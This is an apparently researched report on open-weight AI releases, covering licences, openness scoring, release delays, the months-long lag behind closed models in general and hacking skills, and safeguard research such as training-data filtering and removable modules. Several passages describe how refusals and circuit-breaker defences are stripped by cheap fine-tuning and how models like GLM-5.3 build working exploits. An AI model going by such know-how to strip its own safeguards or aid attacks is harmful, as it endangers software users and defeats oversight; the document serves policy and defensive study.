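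Alibaba makes a similar distinction based on model size. It released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. Few customers can run the larger model themselves, so most will pay for hosting, which Alibaba presumably wants to provide. In both cases, the licence protects the part of the developer's business that free copies would compete with most directly.

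OpenAI's gpt-oss models come with a usage policy as well as the Apache licence. Rules about use are harder to enforce than rules about hosting, because a large cloud company is easier to find and sue than a fraudster with a copy at home. Restrictions on an original model also often go missing when people upload altered copies, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published the framework as a guide to the risks of releasing powerful weights.

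Open-source licences permit what copyright would otherwise forbid, but no settled law establishes that copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, a licence that depends on copyright may be unenforceable. Companies that object to rivals distilling their models therefore tend to rely on their terms of service, which bind only people who agreed to them.

The Linux Foundation has tried to solve some of these problems with OpenMDW, a licence written for models rather than software. It already covers 19 Nvidia models and others from IBM, Poolside and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open-source licences, to approve version 1.1. Many of the more than 90 messages in the public discussion were about the licence's definitions and what would trigger its terms, and RedMonk thought these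 concerns might prevent its approval.

### Models for approved users

At the closed end of the range, OpenAI requires organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, much as Anthropic does for Mythos. Both companies treat this requirement as lasting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai, which restricted a model with similar skills for two weeks and then published its weights.

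Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was capable enough to justify holding back the weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access to include an API. It released the weights after finishing its safety tests, and people were downloading them by 2 September.

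A delay like this can help defenders, because a company that maintains a widely used program could use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals have a copy. But two weeks is a short time to find a flaw, write a fix, and persuade thousands of customers to install it. The delay also does little to make the model itself safer, since fine-tuning can remove any refusals that Z.ai adds. Restricted access of the Mythos kind avoids this problem, but it leaves out defenders who do not qualify or never apply.

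GLM-5.3 also shows how hard it is to separate one release from the next. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and attributes every improvement to further training. A well-equipped group could therefore have tried to train the same skills into GLM-5.2. It would have needed Z.ai's methods and a lot of computing power, so the delay still kept something from attackers, but less than the gap between the two models' test scores suggests.

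The framework by Tse and colleagues gives a general procedure for this kind of decision. A developer places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green models get a full release. Yellow ones go out in stages, to vetted users, or through a hosted service while the developer considers releasing the weights. The developer suspends the release of red ones. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Developers should assume that a skilled team will remove the safeguards, so a capability that is tolerable in a model offered through an API may be too dangerous in one that people can download.

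This framework is a sensible way to think about irreversible releases, and it comes partly from a company that makes them. But it combines the four factors by "holistic judgment" and sets no numerical cut-off. Two honest developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

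Reports that Chinese companies now keep their newest models on their own servers have some basis. Alibaba kept its Max model closed before it opened Qwen 3.8-Max. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Keenable. Until then, K3 was available only through a hosted service. Z.ai first put GLM-5.3-Flash online anonymously, as Ox Alpha, and it became popular before the company confirmed the model was its own and released the weights.

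These cases show delays rather than a lasting retreat from open release. Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model on 20 July but had released its weights a week later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the company's later Kimi K3.1 Pro among open-weight models on 3 December. The change in terms is clearer, since K3, GLM-5.3 and the largest Qwen 3.8-Max all came with conditions that some earlier or smaller models lacked.

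The Chinese developers' release delays could still grow. Meta released early Llama models on the day it announced them, took 96 days to release Llama 3.1, and never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family. Observers in 2024 could see that Llama 3.1 was late, but they could not have known that Meta would never release Behemoth's weights. RedMonk recommends watching whether the Chinese delays lengthen in the same way.

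### Models kept inside the company

Meta announced Behemoth but did not release it, which makes it an unusually well documented example of a strong unreleased model. Developers have no general duty to tell the public that such models exist. Lists compiled by outsiders therefore include only the models that companies chose to reveal, and probably leave out some of the strongest.

A model can affect people outside the company that built it even if they never use it. Meta used its unreleased Behemoth model as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, which it published. Google distils Gemma from Gemini, and Anthropic distils its smaller Haiku models from Opus. Part of what the large model learned thus reaches the public through a smaller, cheaper model, which is the only one outsiders can examine. If the teacher had an unnoticed bias, researchers might find it in the smaller model but be unable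 to trace it to its source.

Keeping a model internal also means that the people best placed to find its faults work for the company that built it. How serious this is depends on how the company uses the model. It is less of a concern if the model only helps to train a small chatbot than if it writes the company's security software.

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the standard definition of open-source software for more than two decades. Its ten points are mostly about licences, which must let people pass the software on, for instance, and can't exclude any field of work. Source code is what a programmer needs to change a program, so a licence that meets the definition and the source code are enough to make software open source.

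AI models don't fit this pattern because their weights are not much like source code. People can fine-tune weights, but they can't read them to learn how the developer made the model. The OSI therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

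The OSI's definition lets a developer withhold training data that it can't legally share, provided it describes where the data came from and how it selected and processed them. For example, a laboratory that trained a diagnostic model on hospital records could not publish the records, but it could still release the model as open source by documenting the records thoroughly and telling others where to obtain similar ones.

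Some free-software advocates object that nobody can fully study a system whose data they can't see. They have a point, because a written description of hospital records would not reveal that one clinic had mislabelled its scans. Meta has made the opposite objection, arguing that older ideas of open source do not capture the complexity of modern models, and has continued to call Llama open source. The OSI's compromise lets open-source projects use medical and other private data, but it makes some of their faults harder to trace.

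The "open source" label matters because it carries goodwill from software, and the licence alone can make a release look more open than it is. Five of the ten most used models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) have a licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves, but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Mozilla's report examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the definition requires. It also describes a full release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

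### Scoring openness

The OSI's definition is a pass-or-fail test, so it is useful for deciding who may use a label but gives developers no credit for meeting only part of it. Other schemes measure degrees of openness.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes by which of their parts are released under an open licence. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's design and final weights, along with documents such as a model card (a short description of the model and its tests). Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I also requires the training data, a research paper and copies of the model from partway through training. To qualify for a class, a model must include every part the class requires.

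Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which marks each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 criteria. These cover the availability of weights, data and code, the quality of the documentation, and the ways people can get and use the model. The separate marks make it easy to see which aspects of a model a company has opened.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice of scheme matters:

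| What the scheme looks at | OSI definition | European index |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights under Apache 2.0 | Meets the requirement | Earns credit |
| Weights before OpenAI's final training | Not a separate requirement | No credit, since OpenAI did not publish them |
| Training code | Fails | No credit |
| Information about training data | Fails | No credit |
| Model card and description of the design | Not a separate requirement | Earns credit |
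| Result | Not open source | Partly open |

Neither result is wrong. "Not open source" would mislead a hospital that wants to run gpt-oss privately, because it has the weights and the permissive licence it needs. "Partly open" would mislead a laboratory that wants to trace an invented fact back to the training data, because gpt-oss is no more useful for that than a model OpenAI never released. The separate criteria are more useful to both than a total.

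The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including where they get their data, how much computing power they use and what they know about the effects of their models. A company can release its models' weights without disclosing much of this, and vice versa. In the 2025 edition the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

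The fall partly reflects new questions and newly included companies, so it overstates how much individual developers changed. The index also gives credit for disclosure regardless of the merits of what a company discloses, so a developer that reports using pirated books would score the same as one that reports buying them.

None of these schemes tests whether a release is safe. A model could fully meet the OSI's definition even if nobody has checked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

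### Which safety tests developers report

Evaluators usually test a closed model by asking it dangerous questions and recording its responses. This makes sense when the developer controls the version that everybody uses. If the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and the original test will have measured a safeguard that the attacker has removed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that can resist thousands of steps of such fine-tuning.

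Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices originated with closed models and overlook risks specific to open weights. Their paper, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2026, proposes four practices for "proportional evaluation", labelled PE1 to PE4, and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

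To test a model with open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend that the developer attack it as a capable adversary would, by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, editing its weights or combining it with other models. The developer would then estimate the marginal risk by comparing the altered version with what people can already get elsewhere. It would repeat the relevant tests whenever it changed the training data, gave the model new tools or chose a different form of release. These tests take much more work than asking the model questions, and a small company may not be able to afford all of them.

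RAND's result reflects poorly on the field, but it does not mean that 36 families are dangerous, because it counts a small model for summarising emails the same as one that can find security flaws. Tse and colleagues would ask for only light checks on models well below the frontier, and the strictest checks on those that exceed the best closed models. The capable families among those that met none of the practices are more worrying.

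An earlier audit by Casper and colleagues shows in more detail where the gaps are. They identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025, and chose the most downloaded model from each. They added six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They then checked the technical report or model card for each of the 16 models for any mention of five safeguards.

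| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 8 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to identify the model and trace its copies | 0 |

Gpt-oss was the model with tampering tests, and OpenAI devoted a separate paper to it. IBM's Granite had a section on its data, while Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences. DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had nothing on any of the five. Of the 80 entries, 71 were blank.

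Casper and colleagues recorded how much information each document gave about a safeguard, but did not judge how well the safeguard worked. They offer three possible explanations for missing information: developers did not use the safeguard, they used it without reporting it, or no good method exists yet. The third is plausible for training models to resist tampering, since researchers have repeatedly undone such training. It is much less plausible for staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, or for testing models after tampering, which OpenAI did in 2025.

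Both reviews found that tests designed for open weights are rare, but they are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. They also go out of date quickly. Casper and colleagues chose their models in October 2025, and the period RAND reviewed ended in April 2026. Z.ai, whose earlier model had blanks in every column, released GLM-5.3 in stages four months later.

### What published documents leave out

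An audit of documents can miss work that a developer did but never wrote up. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to test whether it could reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave outside reviewers an early draft of its methods and first results. One reviewer, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), later published an account of its review. Without that account, readers of the final paper would know much less about what the reviewers saw and when.

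METR's review was also limited to OpenAI's method for these tests. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. An audit that recorded "external review: yes" would be accurate, but readers could easily think METR had approved the release.

An audit's findings also depend on which sources and safeguards it covers. Z.ai announced the staged release of GLM-5.3 in a post on X, so someone who read only model cards and technical reports might have recorded no staging. Casper and colleagues excluded separate safety models that screen another model's inputs and outputs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, because anyone with the weights can switch them off. That is a fair reason when the concern is a determined attacker, but the same tools can protect a hospital that has no wish to remove them.

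Documents can also make a developer look better than it is. A company might test its model with a weak attack, find that its safeguards hold, and report the result truthfully. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods for testing such defences can make them seem more durable than they are. An audit that counts tests would rate this company above one that tested nothing and said so, although its users would know about as little as the other company's.

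With open weights, outsiders can at least run the missing tests. A university with enough computing power can fine-tune a published model and measure what it becomes capable of, which it could not do with Mythos unless Anthropic agreed. But the university can start only after the release, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous model. It may also face legal risk. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and that some have terms that hinder testing of their safeguards.

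## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models usually reach a new level of performance before open-weight models do. The capability lag is the time an open-weight model then takes to match that level. Most recent estimates fall between three and seven months, depending on which skills researchers test and what they count as matching.

### What people can do with the time

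During the lag, people can use a capability only through a host that can monitor them and refuse requests, which gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations. Company researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By 2 September, people were downloading GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own, so defenders had a head start of about five months.

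Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 each, the model worked out the original flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases. A victim only had to load a web page. Defenders who spend most of the lag between closed and open-weight models looking for flaws may have too little time left to install the fixes.

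The lag also delays people who depend on open-weight models. A hospital that must keep its records on site waits months for abilities that customers of a hosted service already have. People with only an ordinary computer wait longer, since the best open-weight models are too large to run on one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of that research organisation's work, models that fit on consumer graphics chips took up to a year to match the frontier, as of August 2025. Anything that lengthens the lag gives defenders more time but also makes these users wait longer.

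### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The lag is the time between any model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. The gap in points is the difference, on a given day, between the best score so far of any model and that of an open-weight model.

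Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, which it reported as about three. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI launched o1-mini that September.

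In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months and the gap at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time between that date and the day being measured.

The result depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older one in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open-weight model could therefore count as having caught up even if it was probably still worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

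The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the first estimate's confidence interval.

### Why eight points is about seven months

A quicker way to convert the gap from points into months is to divide it by the rate at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals just under seven months. OpenAI's releases suggest a similar figure, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

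Epoch's estimate of four months is shorter than seven because its rule counts a statistical tie as a match. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains less than 5 points in four months, so the rule in effect treats the other 3 points of the gap as a tie. Without ties, the lag is six months. The remaining one-month difference is unsurprising, because the frontier moves in jumps that the 14-point trend smooths out.

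For example, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. The frontier had passed that score seven months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1. But a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. If the two models are treated as tied, the lag is measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro, and falls to six months.

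Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later with a score of 157.3. The frontier had passed that level on 5 March, so K3 was a little over four months behind, or under three if a near tie counts. K3 cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from about ten points to five. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, then drops suddenly, so an average over several months can be a poor guide to the lag on any one day.

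The right rule depends on the decision. A bank preparing for attacks should plan around the shorter figure, because attackers can still do a lot of damage with an open-weight model that is probably slightly worse. A hospital that wants an open-weight model as good as a hosted one should expect to wait the longer time.

### The UK study of hacking skills

A general index can hide large differences between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the lag for hacking alone. The institute picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the open-weight models most likely to be in the lead and compared them with older closed models.

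The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for a professional with one to three years' experience and 19 for one with three to ten. The other eight called for more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

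At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These results come from 70 tasks that AISI picked from a set of 96 so that it could include older models. When AISI ran the full set with twenty times as many tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

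The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack starts once the intruder is inside the network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model when it was released.

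AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the simulated network, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how similar the two comparisons were. The gap may have narrowed, but the two ranges overlap.

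The institute puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such simulations. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. No staff or software defended the simulated network, so a model that reached step 11 there might not get as far against a well-defended company.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of running the models elsewhere.

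For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help with a task that V4-Pro occasionally solves, but not with one where it always gets stuck in the same place. Estimates of the lag based on an equal number of attempts per model leave out this advantage.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking, and GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, but the next leading open-weight model was further behind in hacking than overall.

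### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into the most powerful attack it can, with credit for each stage it reaches.

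The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so K3's average understates how dangerous it is.

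UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored less than half as high as the leaders on that benchmark, though it was only about four months behind on Epoch's index of general capability.

Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's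 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on a separate index of hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI found a shorter lag of four months on short tasks for GLM-5.2, a weaker model, but the two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not prove that the gap widened. One likely reason for the longer estimate is that closed models had improved. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains.

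| Estimate | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
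| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates covers Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suspects that open-weight developers tune more aggressively for public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 beat it by 6 percentage points on a public test of software repairs and by 36 on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

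Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests measure different skills and the public one is easier. Easy tests can also hide gaps between models. GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals all scored 95% or more on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models of every period by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

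The lag can disappear when measured on a single favourable benchmark. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding real security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Short tests can also overstate the ability of models that struggle with long tasks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. A reader's comment on the forum post *how far behind are open models* gives METR's figure for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 as 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. On Epoch's general index, the same Kimi model was less than seven months behind. This comparison covers only one older model, but GLM-5.2 also lagged further behind on AISI's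 network attack than on AISI's short tasks.

Finally, Epoch can score only models with enough public results, so its frontier leaves out models that companies keep internal. This makes the technical gap look smaller than it is. The omission matters less for defenders, who cannot prepare with models they are not allowed to use.

### Why the true gap may be smaller

Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, takes work on prompts, tools and settings, and evaluators rarely fully achieve it. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Even a small change to the set-up can matter a lot. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers. People who have the weights can go much further than improving prompts by fine-tuning the model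 for their task.

New open-weight models also take time to enter an index. In October 2025, Epoch AI said the current gap probably looked too large because Epoch didn't have enough results to score recent releases such as gpt-oss-120b.

A more important problem for governance is that the version of a closed model that evaluators test can differ from the one the public uses. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, whereas K3 helped to develop attacks without any such obstacle. A criminal who cannot get past the filters might therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger closed model. The lag that matters for misuse would then be shorter than the measured one, and might not exist.

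### What distillation does to the gap

Distillation could help explain why open-weight models stay so close to closed ones. A developer can give its model some of a closed model's skills by training it on the closed model's answers, without paying for all the research behind them. Distillation can shorten the lag but not remove it, because the developer still has to wait for the closed model to appear.

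Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this would explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little about attacks. If this is right, distillation narrows the gap in everyday skills more than in dangerous ones, and filters meant to stop misuse also make hacking skills harder to copy.

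K3's uneven test results are weak evidence that Moonshot copied Fable 5. K3 would have the same results if Moonshot had copied nothing and concentrated on the coding and office work that most customers pay for. Fable 5 is also unlikely to have made a large difference, because Anthropic suspended it for most of June, so it was available for less than three weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have worked quickly or used older Claude models, but the test scores cannot show whether it did.

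GLM-5.3 also suggests that filters on closed models will not hold back the hacking skills of open-weight models for long. Z.ai only had to train an existing base model further to produce a model that was much better at hacking, which it announced two months after GLM-5.2.

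## Experiments on safeguards and misuse

People who download GLM-5.3 get its hacking skills and any refusals Z.ai trained into it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training, and the developer cannot monitor or ban them. Some researchers have therefore looked for protections that would survive release. Others have assumed the protections will fail and tried to measure how much a model could help someone do harm without them.

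### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

A model that refuses to discuss a subject still contains information about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer to release if it had never been trained on a dangerous subject. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others only on what remained after they filtered out hazardous biology.

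The strictest version of the filter discarded every document flagged by a search for warning words such as "pathogen", about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A gentler version, which the team used only in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small language model that let harmless ones back in. This roughly halved the number discarded in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

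To measure what the models knew, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which a model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The team found no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

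The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of hazard-related text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing defences, which developers add after the main training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It stopped working even after further training on harmless Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting such a model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models.

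Running 10,000 steps takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They are more hopeful that attackers would struggle to find suitable text. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

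Filtered models also answered questions well when the team gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence worked when the team combined retraining with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can look up the information may not need the model. This is only partly reassuring, because Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than novices do, and the same may be true of models trained on a subject. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

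The models were also weak. The team stopped training them once they could answer half the benchmark questions, and never trained them to chat. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Filtering seems to work better for removing exact knowledge found in a small set of documents than for removing general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, it did not reliably make their models harder to turn toxic, perhaps because an insult requires no specialist knowledge. Hacking is also a harder case than biology because people use the same skills to find a flaw whether they want to repair it or exploit it, so a filter that made GLM-5.3 useless to criminals might also make it useless to the people who maintain Firefox.

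### Confining a skill to a removable module

Filtering removes knowledge from the model for every user, including those with a legitimate need for it. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology when the general public does not. A developer could train a separate model for each, but this would be far too expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to serve both groups from a single training run. The work is a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company.

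One method adds small modules to the main network, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The main network trains on general text. Virology papers always train the virology module, but train the main network only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later remove without changing the main network.

Roland and colleagues score the modular model against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means that it predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model, and a score of 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

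The first experiment used a tiny model of 26 million weights and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which could be removed. The modular model scored 0.95 on the removable topics it kept and 0.94 on general ones, compared with 0.96 on both for models trained separately on filtered data. With stories about deadlines removed, it scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model.

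A more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialist code. The modular model again came close to the filtered ones and was nearly as good as the ordinary model on general text. Training five filtered models took five times as much computing power as training the modular one. Developers can also switch on the four modules in 16 combinations, so one training run could serve customers with different needs.

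The method had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. In one experiment, the team labelled only half the training text by subject. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as harmless, so the filtered models learned the hazardous material in it and scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so this advantage may matter more in practice than the small differences elsewhere.

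The team also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Removal became more thorough as the models grew, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Anthropic cautions that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A very large model without its virology module might therefore be better at virology than a small one that was never restricted.

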